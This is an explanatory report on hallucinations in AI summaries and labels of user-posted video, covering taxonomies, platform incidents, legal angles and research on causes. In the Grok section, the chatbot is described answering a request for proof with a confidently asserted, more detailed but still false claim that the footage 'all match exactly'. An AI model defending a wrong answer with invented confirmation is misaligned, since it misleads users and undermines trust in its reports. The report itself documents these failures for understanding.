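# Hallucination in AI-generated summaries and labels of user-posted video, and the safeguards against it

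## What do AI video summaries and labels do, and what counts as a hallucination?

AI summaries and labels are short texts that software generates about videos people upload to platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. A summary describes in free text what a video shows or says. A label is a tag, such as a topic, product or policy category, from a fixed or open list. The software is increasingly a video language model, which takes video frames, and often sound or a transcript, as input and produces text. These models are prone to hallucinations, which are plausible-sounding statements about a video that contradict it or have no support in it.

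### Where viewers meet these texts

The most obvious place for an AI summary is under the post. In 2024 YouTube showed AI summaries on select videos, next to the creator's description, to help people judge whether a video suited them before watching. In 2026 TikTok tried "AI overviews", which some users saw when they expanded a video's caption, as McMahon reported in *TikTok scales back AI-generated video descriptions after absurd errors*.

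YouTube offers a chat assistant beside the player called Ask YouTube, which runs on Google's Gemini models. A viewer picks a suggested prompt or types a question about the video. The answers draw on material from YouTube and the web, according to YouTube's help page, so a reply about a video can contain facts that are not in the video. At the end of November 2026, YouTube extended the assistant to some live streams, where people who join late can ask what they missed. Oberoi (2026) suggested in *Ask YouTube now lets you catch up on live streams* that streamers might then have to recap less often.

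Ask YouTube is also the name of a search tool that returns a written answer with video clips, each starting at the timestamp most relevant to the question. Romero (2026) reported in *YouTube's contextual AI search rolls out to all users* that all mobile users in the United States got access in October 2026. By mid-October, YouTube was also testing AI previews at the top of its ordinary desktop results for how-to and open-ended queries. In *YouTube's new search feature takes a page from Google Search*, Siddiqui (2026) worried about creators' income if viewers no longer need to click through to the full video. People who don't open the video also miss any evidence in it that the answer is wrong.

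General search engines also draw on user-posted video. The search-marketing platform SE Ranking analysed the sources Google cited for more than 50,000 German-language health queries in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. Google cited YouTube most, more than 20,000 times, ahead of hospitals and medical publishers, according to Digital Watch's *AI Overviews leans heavily on YouTube for health information*. Google can cite a video without a model having processed its pictures. Peec AI's *YouTube in AI search*, a vendor's study of 30 million sources, documents some Google answers taken directly from a video's description and others from its automatic transcript.

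Viewers rarely read labels as text, but they notice their effects. A topic tag affects which videos come up in a search. When automatic product tagging is on, YouTube identifies products in a video and tags them for the creator, and viewers see a shopping button or sticker that leads to a list of things to buy. In moderation, a policy category can determine whether a video stays online. TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, about 153 million of them through automated detection, and reinstated more than 8 million after further review, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 175 million videos globally in Q4 2025*. Notices that mark a video as AI-made are a different kind of label, because they describe how the video was made rather than what is in it. TikTok has helped put these notices on more than 1.3 billion videos, according to ITWeb.

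### From upload to published text

A 30-second phone clip recorded at 30 frames per second contains 900 still pictures, most of which never reach the model. Developers pass along only some of the frames, a step known as frame sampling. According to Google's developer guide, Gemini samples one frame per second by default, so the model receives 30 of the 900. Google warns in the same guide that fast action may lose detail at this rate.

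A visual encoder, a neural network for images or video, then converts the sampled frames into numbers that a language model can process alongside words. Language models handle input in small units called tokens. In Gemini, each frame takes up 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution, and each second of sound takes up 32. The system also inserts a timestamp for every second. The whole clip comes to roughly 3,000 tokens at low resolution and 9,000 at high resolution.

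Speech can enter as sound, as in this case, or as a transcript that speech-recognition software produces from the soundtrack. A platform can add the poster's title, caption and hashtags. The language model receives all this with an instruction such as "summarise this video in three sentences" and generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on both the input and the model's prior, which is what its training makes likely before it receives any frames of the video. The platform then publishes the result as a summary or stores it as a label, with or without human review (a check by a person such as the poster, a moderator or a viewer).

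Google now also offers an alternative to this fixed procedure. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, announced a mode in which the model starts from the question and loads only the stretches of video it needs, as frames, sound or transcript. It can sample more than one frame per second to examine a fast movement, or answer from the transcript alone. In an example from Google's guide, the model loads a lecture's transcript to find the main topics, then loads some frames to check the slides. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy, and plans to use the mode for Ask YouTube on the page where people watch videos.

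Under either procedure, a claim in the text has to agree with the whole video, including the 870 frames that the model never received.

### What counts as a hallucination

A single sentence in a summary can be partly right and partly wrong, so it is useful to judge a summary claim by claim, where a claim is one checkable statement. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (Nakada, Saito and colleagues, 2025) examines even smaller units, down to single words and phrases. Two video language models described videos in one sentence each, and annotators marked the exact words that were wrong in 1,167 of these descriptions. The paper's running example is the sentence "The video shows a man playing the drums in the school", describing a video of a woman playing drums in a place that nobody could identify from the picture. The sentence is right about the drums. Errors like "man" are called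 contradictory because they conflict with the video, while "in the school" is called invented because the video neither supports nor contradicts it.

This distinction between contradicting a source and adding to it is older than the work on video. Researchers often call a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an addition an extrinsic hallucination. Additions can be harder to check. One frame of the drummer is enough to refute "man", but to reject "in the school" a checker has to go through the entire clip and find no sign of a school, and even then the sentence might be true.

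Both kinds are failures of grounding, which is how well a claim is supported by what is shown or said in the video. Summaries can also have several other problems, real or apparent, that are not failures of grounding.

An omission is something central to the video that the summary leaves out. A summary of a street scene might correctly describe the shops, the weather and the music but leave out the car crash that made people share the clip. This report counts omissions separately from hallucinations because checking each claim in a summary can't reveal what is missing.

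A fair paraphrase changes the wording or the level of detail and adds nothing. If a video shows a pinch of salt going into a pot, "she seasons the soup" is fair, but "she adds salt and pepper" isn't, because the video shows no pepper.

A summary that repeats a factual error from the video is not a hallucination, because grounding concerns whether the text matches the video, not whether either is accurate. Suppose a cook tells the camera that searing a steak seals in the juices, which is a myth. The summary "the cook explains that searing seals in the juices" is faithful to the video. If the summary drops "the cook explains that" and presents the myth as fact, it still matches its source and is not a hallucination, but it spreads the error with less warning than the video gave.

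Ask YouTube can also make true statements that don't come from the video, because it is designed to draw on the web as well. If a viewer asks where Parmesan comes from and the assistant answers "Italy", the answer is a general fact that can be checked in a reference work. "The cook uses Parmesan from a dairy in Parma" is a claim about the video. If the clip shows only grated cheese, with no wrapper and no mention of its origin, the claim is unsupported by the video and counts as a hallucination, even if the cook did buy the cheese in Parma.

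The same reasoning applies to labels, if it is clear what a label means. A "blender" tag on a cooking video would normally mean that a blender appears in it. But under YouTube's *Tag products in your content*, creators may in some cases tag products that only relate to the content, such as headphones on a video that demonstrates a phone. A headphones tag on that video would not be false if no headphones appear, because it means only that they relate to the content.

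### Distortion and fabrication

The distinction between contradiction and addition comes from research on text and has no separate category for time. *Distorted or Fabricated* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video language models, instead sorts errors by whether the thing a claim describes is visible in the video at all.

Dynamic distortion is an error in which a claim describes something visible in the video but gets its order, duration, count or identity wrong. It has two subtypes. Errors of spatiotemporal dynamics concern time and movement, such as reversing two events, stretching a brief action into a long one, or miscounting repetitions. Referential inconsistency means merging things that the video keeps separate, such as treating two people from different scenes as one person or moving an action from one setting to another.

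If nothing visible supports the claim, the error is content fabrication, again with two subtypes. Context-driven fabrication comes from the prior: an object or a setting suggests an event that never takes place. One benchmark in the survey contains videos in which somebody shoots a watermelon and the watermelon stays whole, to test whether models nevertheless report that it breaks. Audio-visual conflict is the subtype in which sound overrides the picture. A model reports lightning because there is thunder on the soundtrack, or calls a neutral face excited because the voice is cheerful. (Why models make these errors is a separate matter, which comes later.)

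Huang and colleagues turn this into a test for classifying any claim already known to be wrong. Their borderline example is "The person is standing up". If the video shows the person sitting down, the error is dynamic distortion, because the model has reversed the direction of the movement. If no movement between sitting and standing is visible, the error is content fabrication. For live streams, they apply the test to each claim within the period it covers.

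Researchers have studied some subtypes more than others. Of the 19 benchmarks in the survey, eight test spatiotemporal dynamics, three test referential inconsistency, and three test audio-visual conflict.

The test doesn't quite fit the survey's own definition. Huang and colleagues define video hallucination as plausible text that contradicts the "observable spatiotemporal evidence" in the video, which in practice means what is visible. Read strictly, this definition covers "man" in the drumming example but not "in the school", which contradicts nothing visible. Yet their category of content fabrication clearly includes claims that merely lack visible support. Counting such claims as hallucinations is sensible and matches the definition at the start of this section.

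Speech is a bigger problem, because many user-posted videos consist of a person talking to the camera, and a summary of them mostly reports what the person said. Suppose a pharmacist tells viewers to take one tablet a day. "She recommends two tablets a day" is a dangerous error, but it falls outside the definition because no frame contradicts it. No frame supports the correct summary, "She recommends one tablet a day", so a checker with only the pictures cannot tell the two apart. The survey treats sound as a non-visual cue that may mislead a model, which is reasonable for thunder and lightning, but the soundtrack is the evidence for claims about speech. The remedy is to check each claim against the part of the video that could confirm it: the pictures for what happens, the soundtrack for what people say, and on-screen text where there is any. The survey's classes still work with that change,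 since a summary can put a speaker's points in the wrong order, attribute a remark to the wrong person, or report advice that nobody gave.

### Five sentences about one cooking clip

In an invented 30-second clip, a woman in a green apron melts butter in a pan and adds a sliced onion. The picture cuts to a man at the same counter, who cracks two eggs into a bowl and whisks them. Meanwhile, the woman says from off camera, "Three eggs is plenty." The clip ends with the eggs still in the bowl.

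The sentence "A woman fries onion in butter" is a fair paraphrase, and the frames support it. If it were the whole summary, it would omit the man and the eggs, which are half the clip. The decision test cannot detect this omission.

The summary "She puts the onion in the pan and then adds butter" describes two actions that are visible in the video but reverses their order. This error is a spatiotemporal type of dynamic distortion.

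The sentence "A woman fries onion, then cracks two eggs into a bowl" describes visible actions and gives the right count, but it attributes two people's actions to one woman. This error is a referential inconsistency, which is also a dynamic distortion.

The sentence "They pour the eggs over the onion and fold the omelette" is a context-driven fabrication. Eggs, onion and a hot pan make an omelette very likely, and the pair may well have cooked one after the camera stopped, but no frame shows it and the clip contains no other evidence of it.

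"The man cracks three eggs" is the hard one to classify. The clip shows him cracking eggs and only the count is wrong, which points to dynamic distortion. But a remark on the soundtrack includes the number three, and Huang and colleagues call it audio-visual conflict, a type of content fabrication, when sound overrides the picture. They describe their classes as mutually exclusive, so the choice depends on where the model got the number. That can't be determined from the sentence alone, because a model that miscounted from 30 sampled frames could have produced the same words. Running the model again without the sound can help show the source. If the answer changes to two eggs, the remark probably caused the error. Without such a rerun, an annotator should record only a wrong count, which anyone can check against the clip.

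## What happened when platforms put AI summaries on users' videos?

TikTok scaled back its AI overviews in May 2026 because of crude, absurd errors. Other platforms have published AI text that was less absurd but potentially more harmful, including a summary that linked a streamer to child murder and chatbot replies that placed news footage in the wrong country.

### TikTok's AI overviews

TikTok meant its AI overviews to describe a video or add context. Users began posting about the test in January 2026. By late April the feature seemed to have reached many more people, though still only some users in the United States and the Philippines, as McMahon reported for the BBC. On 28 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) described people who had tapped to expand a caption, got a large block of AI text instead, and wanted to know how to turn it off.

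The news outlet Business Insider collected some of TikTok's inaccurate AI overviews. One described a video of the dancer Charli D'Amelio talking to the camera as "a collection of various blueberries with different ...". The overview for a post by the singer Shakira described "a repetitive sequence of several distinct blue shapes" moving across the screen, according to *TikTok's AI Overviews Probably Thinks This Story Is a Blueberry*, a CNET article. Overviews also misdescribed a post by Olivia Rodrigo and called a dog-training clip a display of origami.

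Users found more inaccurate overviews. The one under a performance by the ballroom dancers Reagan and Juli To described "a person repeatedly striking their head with a rubber chicken". Two other videos got the same sentence with a hammer in place of the chicken, though neither contained violence or tools. The creator Brett Vanderbrook posted a series of bad overviews, including one that described a comedy sketch as a demonstration of a clever way to cut through water.

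The BBC also saw screenshots of accurate overviews, but in early May TikTok limited the feature to products. Accounts differ slightly on what the new version does. McMahon reports that it suggests products similar to those in the video, while CNET cites a TikTok spokesperson who told Business Insider that it identifies the products shown. The difference affects what counts as an error, because a feature that suggests similar products can show a different jacket from the one in the video without being wrong.

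TikTok said that it had found the cause of the errors but did not say what it was. The blueberry description looks like what Huang and colleagues' survey calls content fabrication, since nothing visible in the video supports it. But that assumes a model processed D'Amelio's video and wrote this text about it. If a software fault had attached overviews to the wrong videos, viewers would have seen the same thing, and the text might have been a fair description of another video. The repeated sentence about people striking their heads suggests that the model may instead have received damaged input, or almost none, and defaulted to a few stock descriptions. Both explanations are conjecture. Only TikTok could distinguish between them, by checking which file and which frames the model received for each overview.

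These cases are also very weak evidence of how often the overviews were wrong, because the reports describe about eight bad ones without saying how many were generated in total. People share overviews that are funny, so the collection misses most of the accurate ones and probably most of the dull mistakes, such as a wrong number of eggs. To measure an error rate, researchers have to choose the videos before they see what the model writes about them.

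There is not much evidence of harm either. The OECD's *TikTok Scales Back AI Video Summaries After Generating Bizarre Errors*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes "widespread misinformation and reputational harm" to the overviews, but the entry's text is itself AI-generated. McMahon describes people mocking the overviews but doesn't mention anyone who believed one.

### A joke in a YouTube live chat

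In August 2024, YouTube was testing a tool that summarized a live stream's chat in one paragraph for people who had missed the stream. After one broadcast, a Pokémon streamer known as Shiny Catherine found a summary beside the recording that read, "Viewers in the chat are divided on whether or not Catherine murdered 5 kids." She said the chat had only called her purple.

People who replied to her complaint worked out a likely explanation, which Tubefilter's *Murder, she wrote* retells. Catherine and her viewers had been discussing *Five Nights at Freddy's*, a series of horror games whose main villain, William Afton, murdered five children and often appears as a figure called "Purple Guy". If the explanation is right, the model treated a remark about a colour as a reference to Afton and attributed his crimes to the person whom the chat was calling purple. It then presented the teasing as a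 dispute between viewers who believed in the murders and viewers who didn't.

The summary described the chat, so watching the recording would not have disproved it. A sceptical viewer would have had to read back through the messages and know the game well enough to recognise the joke. The summary only reported a debate and did not directly accuse Catherine, but a stranger who read it would still think her own audience took the question seriously. Tubefilter pointed out that the summary was among the first things people would see.

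### Grok and news footage

On X, people can get an AI description of almost any video by tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, under the post. Grok answers in a public reply. During breaking news, people often want to know whether a clip is real, or where and when it was filmed, which the footage alone may not show.

Sometimes Grok gets even the visible events wrong. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a passer-by, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. When a user asked about a video of the struggle, Grok said it was an old viral clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park until a branch fell on a parked car. *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* (Silk, 2025) reported that X users attached a note marking the answer as misleading. Grok also mistook another scene from the attack for footage of Cyclone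 Alfred, a storm from earlier that year, and changed its answer only after a user pressed it to look again, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025).

Anyone who watches the Bondi clip can see that there is no man in a palm tree, but a wrong place or date is much harder to detect. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and footage of the damaged building spread on X. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) followed Grok's answers about one such video. Some replies placed it in Peshawar, Pakistan, after a Taliban attack on a school in 2014, and others placed it in Kabul in 2021, after an attack by a branch of Islamic State. Later replies correctly placed it in Minab, where the reporter Nilo Tabrizy had located the building. Grok gave all three answers with high confidence within about a day.

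The exchange about Peshawar shows why asking for evidence may not help. When a user asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News report, but its footage looked nothing like the clip. When a user objected, Grok gave an answer that was more detailed than its original one but just as wrong, claiming that the crowds, smoke, debris and a silver car "all match exactly".

In other cases the false claim started with the person who posted the video. In March 2026, somebody shared footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station with a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv, and Grok told a user that it showed firefighters at a building in Tel Aviv. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, matched the clip to the original (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026).

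The same charity had already found this pattern in Google Lens, a tool that searches the web using a picture. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact searched stills from misleading videos it had previously checked. The AI overviews for at least ten clips failed to recognise inauthentic footage or made false claims about it. In four cases, they repeated the claims circulating with the video. For instance, one overview identified a crowded beach, apparently in Goa, as Dover Beach, because posts had presented the people on it as asylum seekers arriving in Britain.

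Google reproduced some of these errors and blamed its search results, which had paired the right picture with false text from posts and web pages. It said that the overviews rarely hallucinate. Even if the model summarised its sources faithfully, "this is Dover Beach" is a hallucination under this report's definition, because it is a claim about the footage that the footage doesn't support. A false overview is also worse for the viewer than no overview, because it seems to confirm the poster's false caption independently.

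Copying does not explain every case. Full Fact also searched two stills taken moments apart from a clip of *Arma 3*, a military video game. One overview described a weapon system intercepting incoming projectiles, and the other described a SpaceX rocket launch.

Grok has also identified footage correctly, including the Minab video in its later replies. ASL19 publishes Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that traced key footage to the school. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports 560 mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies by 8 April, across 17 languages, and gives examples of Grok using Factnameh's findings to answer correctly. A few months earlier, ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) had described Grok giving wrong times and places, and answers that changed with the language of the question. The two accounts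 are compatible, and neither gives an error rate. The count covers only replies that mention Factnameh, which are probably more accurate than the rest.

### What the person who posted the video can do

Catherine couldn't switch the summary off, which would have been the simplest remedy. YouTube's support team told her that creators had no way to opt out of the experiment. TikTok said users could report an overview or send feedback. This helps a platform find bad summaries, but the platform still decides whether and when to act, and a video may get most of its views before then.

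Posters on X have more ways to respond, because Grok's answers are public and anyone can dispute them underneath. Users can also propose a community note, a correction that X displays on a post if enough contributors with differing views rate it as helpful. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined replies about an inauthentic video from that conflict. After a community note appeared, Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video wasn't genuine, but in other replies it still described the video as apparently real. A poster who gets one answer corrected therefore can't assume that the next person who asks will get the corrected version.

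Fact-checkers can improve the material that a chatbot finds. ASL19 recommends that they mark up their articles in ClaimReview, a standard format that lets software identify the claim and the verdict, and check whether their websites block AI crawlers. In a survey it cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked them and another 22.6% didn't know. These steps may help with a famous war video, but they are unlikely to help someone whose cooking clip has a false summary, because no fact-checker will write about it.

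The remaining option is to sue. Catherine wrote that the murder summary felt "legally problematic", and she had a point. In the United States, someone suing for defamation generally has to show that the publisher communicated a false statement of fact about an identifiable person to somebody else and was at least negligent, and usually that the statement caused harm. D'Amelio would struggle to sue over the blueberry summary because no reasonable reader would take it as a fact about her. The murder summary names its subject and mentions a serious crime, but YouTube could argue that readers would recognise a garbled joke, or that the summary only reports what viewers were discussing.

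Platforms have another possible defence in Section 230, the American law that protects them from liability for what their users post. It fits AI summaries poorly, because the platform's own software wrote the offending sentence, not the user who posted the video.

Early lawsuits over AI text have involved written answers rather than videos. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview containing the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River said it had lost customers as a result.

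A streamer in Catherine's position would have one advantage over Walters, because YouTube put the murder summary beside a public recording, where any visitor could read it. ChatGPT gave its false answer about Walters to a single journalist, who checked it.

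## Why do models describe things that are not in the video?

A video language model receives only part of a video and fills in the rest with what its training makes likely. Information is lost when software samples frames, encodes them or transcribes speech. False details come from what the model learned in training, from a soundtrack that doesn't match the picture, or from another part of the same video. Researchers have tested most of these causes, often on open models (those anyone can download), but a few are plausible and untested.

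### Frame sampling

If software takes one frame every T seconds, an event that lasts d seconds appears in at least one frame with probability min(1, d/T). An event at least T seconds long always appears in a frame. A shorter event appears only if it starts in the d seconds before a frame is taken, which is a fraction d/T of the time between frames.

If a model receives one frame per second, a 0.4-second impact, such as a ball hitting a window, has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame. Developers often cap the total number of frames as well. If a model receives 64 frames from a ten-minute video, the frames are about 9.4 seconds apart and the chance falls to about 4%. Even a three-second event appears only about a third of the time. Counting is harder because every repetition has to appear. If the ball hits the window three times at unrelated moments, the chance that all three impacts appear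 at one frame per second is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models with 1,000 questions about brief events. For 300 of the questions, they timed all 609 events that the answers depended on. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, so the formula gives it a 54% chance of appearing at one frame per second. Reviewers examined the frames that five models received at that rate and found clear evidence of only 42% to 44% of the events. This is lower partly because a frame can fall within an event without showing it clearly. At eight frames per second, the reviewers found evidence of 90% to 97%.

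Missing frames cause wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 27% of the questions correctly when given one frame per second and 38% when given five. The open model Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 31% to 16% when the researchers removed the frames that showed the crucial events.

But frame sampling can't be the whole explanation. Gemini did no better at eight or 16 frames per second than at five. At eight frames per second, the reviewers judged that four open models had enough evidence for at least 278 of the 300 questions, yet the models answered 21% to 32% of those correctly. People who watched a sample of the videos answered correctly 84% of the time.

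A model that misses an event between two frames has only left something out. It hallucinates if it then describes what probably happened between them. If one frame shows a ball in the air and the next shows people staring at a window, a summary might say that the window broke.

### Lost motion and neglected frames

Many video language models encode each frame with a network designed for still images. To save tokens, some then pool the results by averaging the numbers for several frames or parts of frames. An average ignores order, so if a man sitting down and a man standing up pass through the same positions, averaging over the whole movement gives the same result for both. Huang and colleagues identify still-image encoders and pooling as a frequent cause of errors about time.

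*Time Blindness* (2025) isolated this problem with videos whose content is visible only in the change from frame to frame. Any single frame looks like noise. Three people identified about 95% of the content at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59% at ten and none at one. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every rate. The videos are artificial and the models are now old. The experiment also doesn't show where the information was lost, since the encoder may have kept some that the language model may have failed to use.

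In ordinary videos, models lose only some of the information about the order of frames. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues shuffled the frames given to three newer open models, accuracy fell by two to eight percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counting questions almost halved, from 21% to 11%. If the models had lost the order completely, shuffling would have made no difference.

Counting errors can also help distinguish this cause from sampling, which can hide events but can't create them. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) reports a test with simple timed events, such as a bouncing ball and blinking. At two frames per second, one small Qwen model's counts were far too high, while those of two larger models from the same family were too low. Missing frames could explain only the low counts.

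Even a well-encoded frame may have little influence on the answer. When a language model generates a word, it gives each part of its input a weight, called attention. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two older open models tended to give the most attention to a frame in one position, almost regardless of the video. Video-LLaVA favoured the first frame and LLaVA-NeXT-Video the seventh. When the researchers replaced the favoured frame with a black picture, most of the attention stayed on the same position.

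They then blocked the favoured frame inside LLaVA-NeXT-Video, and its accuracy on a hallucination test rose from 27.1% to 29.3%. Blocking a random frame lowered accuracy slightly. The fixation therefore seems to cause some errors in that model, but a gain of about two points leaves most of its errors unexplained.

### Priors that fill gaps

If the frames show a kitchen, a pan and a person, a model is likely to describe cooking even if nobody cooks. Such guesses are often right, because most people filmed at a stove are cooking. Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, their questions without the videos, and it still answered 11% of the open-ended ones correctly. But such a guess makes the summary false when the person is cleaning the stove.

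In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined a related tendency that they call the narrative prior, in which models describe a coherent story rather than what the frames show. They made 9,000 test videos by inserting a clip from one video into another. Every inserted clip was at least an eighth as long as the video it went into, so that frame sampling would not skip it. This helps separate the effect of the prior from the effect of missing frames.

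Most of the models invented events or left real ones out. In one of the paper's examples, a model describing a resort advertisement invented an event that connected two separate scenes. In another, a model left out a shot of a noise meter that interrupted the story of a vacuum-cleaner advertisement. The errors varied with the position of the inserted clip and its similarity to the rest of the video. People who post memes and compilations often splice videos together.

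Prior expectations also affect how models connect events. *VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 574 clips of *Mr. Bean*, a British comedy whose main character does everyday things in strange ways. In one clip, he takes the flowers out of a vase and puts meat in it. The questions asked why he did something, what happened next, or what else happened during a longer event. Some wrong options suited the scene, and others suited only the wording of the question. The models analysed more often chose the wrong options that suited the scene. This suggests that they used the pictures, but mainly to guess what usually happens in such a place.

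The researchers also asked each question about a clip in which the event did not happen, so the correct response was to say that the video did not contain the answer. People did this 97% of the time, GPT-4o 69% and Gemini 3 Pro 45%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, did so less than 3% of the time. In most other cases it presumably picked an explanation for an event that wasn't in the clip.

In a third test, models had to decide whether one event caused another, was its effect, or had no causal link to it. Of the 1,511 pairs, 1,238 had no link, so a model that always answered "none" would have scored 82%. Eleven of the 14 small open models scored below 15%, so they almost certainly claimed causal links between most of the unrelated pairs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 30% on a sample of 200 pairs, while people scored 87%.

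Short connecting words in a summary, such as "because", should therefore be checked against the video. "He takes out the flowers and puts meat in the vase" describes two visible actions. "He takes out the flowers because they have wilted" adds a reason, which a reader could easily miss because it makes the scene more sensible.

### When sound and picture disagree

Sound and picture usually agree in the videos that models learn from, so each predicts the other well. When they conflict, the model may describe what one of them suggests and ignore the other.

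Huang and colleagues' survey covers tests of whether sound makes a model describe things the video doesn't show. One of these tests, AVHBench, has 5,302 yes-or-no questions about 2,136 short videos. Some questions check whether music makes a model report a person dancing, or whether birdsong makes it report a chirping bird that isn't visible.

Several newer papers document the reverse, in which the picture overrides the sound. In an example from *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026), the open model VideoLLaMA2 was given only the pictures and reported the sound of digging because digging tools were in view. When the researchers added the real soundtrack, the model still reported digging, along with a barking dog that was not there. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) tested models on objects that are visible but silent, and most failed to detect the silence.

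*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a mechanism. The researchers examined open models layer by layer while the models described videos with mismatched sound. The middle layers contained usable information about the sound, but in the later layers the picture dominated and kept that information out of the answer. When the researchers blocked the picture in those later layers, the models recovered much of their understanding of the sound.

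These findings don't contradict the earlier ones, because AVHBench's dancing questions test whether misleading sound distorts a model's account of the picture, while the newer tests check whether a misleading picture distorts its account of the sound. Together, the results show that conflict between sound and picture causes hallucinations, but not that sound generally has the stronger influence. For recent open models, the picture may have more influence.

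Models may miss quiet sounds even when there is no conflict. In one recording from *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026), coins clink briefly while somebody talks, and none of the model versions compared in the paper reported the clink.

### Merged people and scenes

Suppose a ten-minute vlog shows a woman in a red coat buying bread and, eight minutes later, her sister in a similar coat leaving a gym. A model might write, "She goes to the gym after buying bread," which wrongly attributes both visible actions to one woman.

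Huang and colleagues attribute such errors to models' limited ability to track people and places over long stretches. Frame sampling probably makes this worse because, with more than nine seconds between frames, the model may never receive a frame showing the moment when one sister hands over to the other, or the caption that introduces the second sister.

Researchers have found in tests that models merge separate things. One benchmark in the survey, ELV-Halluc, uses about 4,800 pairs of videos and texts to test whether a model places an object or action from one part of a YouTube video in another. Another, EGOILLUSION, uses footage from body-worn cameras to test, for example, whether a model mistakes the person wearing the camera for somebody else.

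It is less certain that length itself causes the merging. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the *Moment-Video* questions fell from 41% for clips of five to ten seconds to 5% for videos of three minutes or more. But only 21 videos were that long, and because the questions concerned brief events, the drop may reflect trouble finding a moment rather than telling people apart. A merger also doesn't require a long video, since one cut in the cooking clip from the first section made "a woman fries onion, then cracks two eggs" an easy mistake.

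### Speech that nobody spoke

A summary often depends on a transcript, which can contain sentences that aren't in the soundtrack. Much of the research on this concerns Whisper, a free speech-recognition model from OpenAI. Whisper has an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that writes text. The decoder is a language model, so it has learned which words are likely to follow others. When there is little or no speech to transcribe, it relies on those patterns and still writes fluent text, often a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching".

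*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the best-known measurement, from 2024. Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example by adding violence or false authority. The transcripts contained more invented text when speakers paused for longer.

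Later researchers tested audio with no speech and got much higher rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such inputs in work by Barański and colleagues. In Zolkepli's tests, the same model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of background room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as text, it wrote something for every clip.

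These percentages depend heavily on the audio chosen, the software settings and what counts as output, so Whisper has no single error rate on silence. The music figure may also be too high, because Zolkepli describes only the third group as checked for voices, and some of the words may be real lyrics.

In another comparison, more relevant to user-posted video, Whisper transcribed 8,000 clips from each of several collections. Zolkepli flagged clips whose transcripts contained long repetitions or words where a voice detector found no speech. This happened with 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of YouTube clips with a lot of background noise, but only 0.41% from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the spoken parts. Whisper is therefore much more likely to hallucinate on a video of a dog playing to background music than on one of a person talking in a quiet room.

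Two experiments support the explanation. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues (2025) took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added sounds they had found to trigger many hallucinations, placing them before, after or over the speech. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on clips without speech, paired with empty transcripts, and on recordings in which a synthetic voice actually spoke the stock phrases. The best retrained version wrote words for only 2.4% of the room-noise clips, which suggests that the original version had not learned when to write nothing.

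An invented sentence in a transcript can easily become an invented event in a summary. If the transcript of the dog video ends with an invented "thank you for watching", a summary that follows the transcript may say that the owner thanks viewers, which never happens in the video. None of these tests covers the speech recognition that YouTube or TikTok uses, or models such as Gemini that can process sound directly, so the size of the problem on those platforms is unknown.

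### Details that the speaker left out

A model may also transcribe a speaker correctly and then add facts from its general knowledge. Suppose a gardener tells viewers to water their tomatoes regularly, and the model writes that she recommends watering them twice a week. Many gardening guides give a number, which makes the model more likely to add one. The summary misreports what she said, even if twice a week is good advice.

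This cause is plausible but untested, since none of the experiments above isolates it. The summary that linked the streamer Shiny Catherine to child murder may be a real example, if the model drew on its knowledge of a horror game, but nobody outside YouTube can confirm that it did.

Researchers could run a fairly simple test by recording the gardener's advice twice, once without a number and once with an unusual one, such as every nine days. If summaries of the first version added a number, or summaries of the second changed nine days to something more common, the model's general knowledge would be the likely cause. The researchers would need to give the model a correct transcript to rule out speech recognition errors.

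### Why short social clips are hard

Short clips avoid some of these problems. A 20-second clip sampled at one frame per second yields 20 frames, well below a limit of 64, and it has fewer scenes for the model to mix up. Short clips are hard for models to describe mainly because of how people make them.

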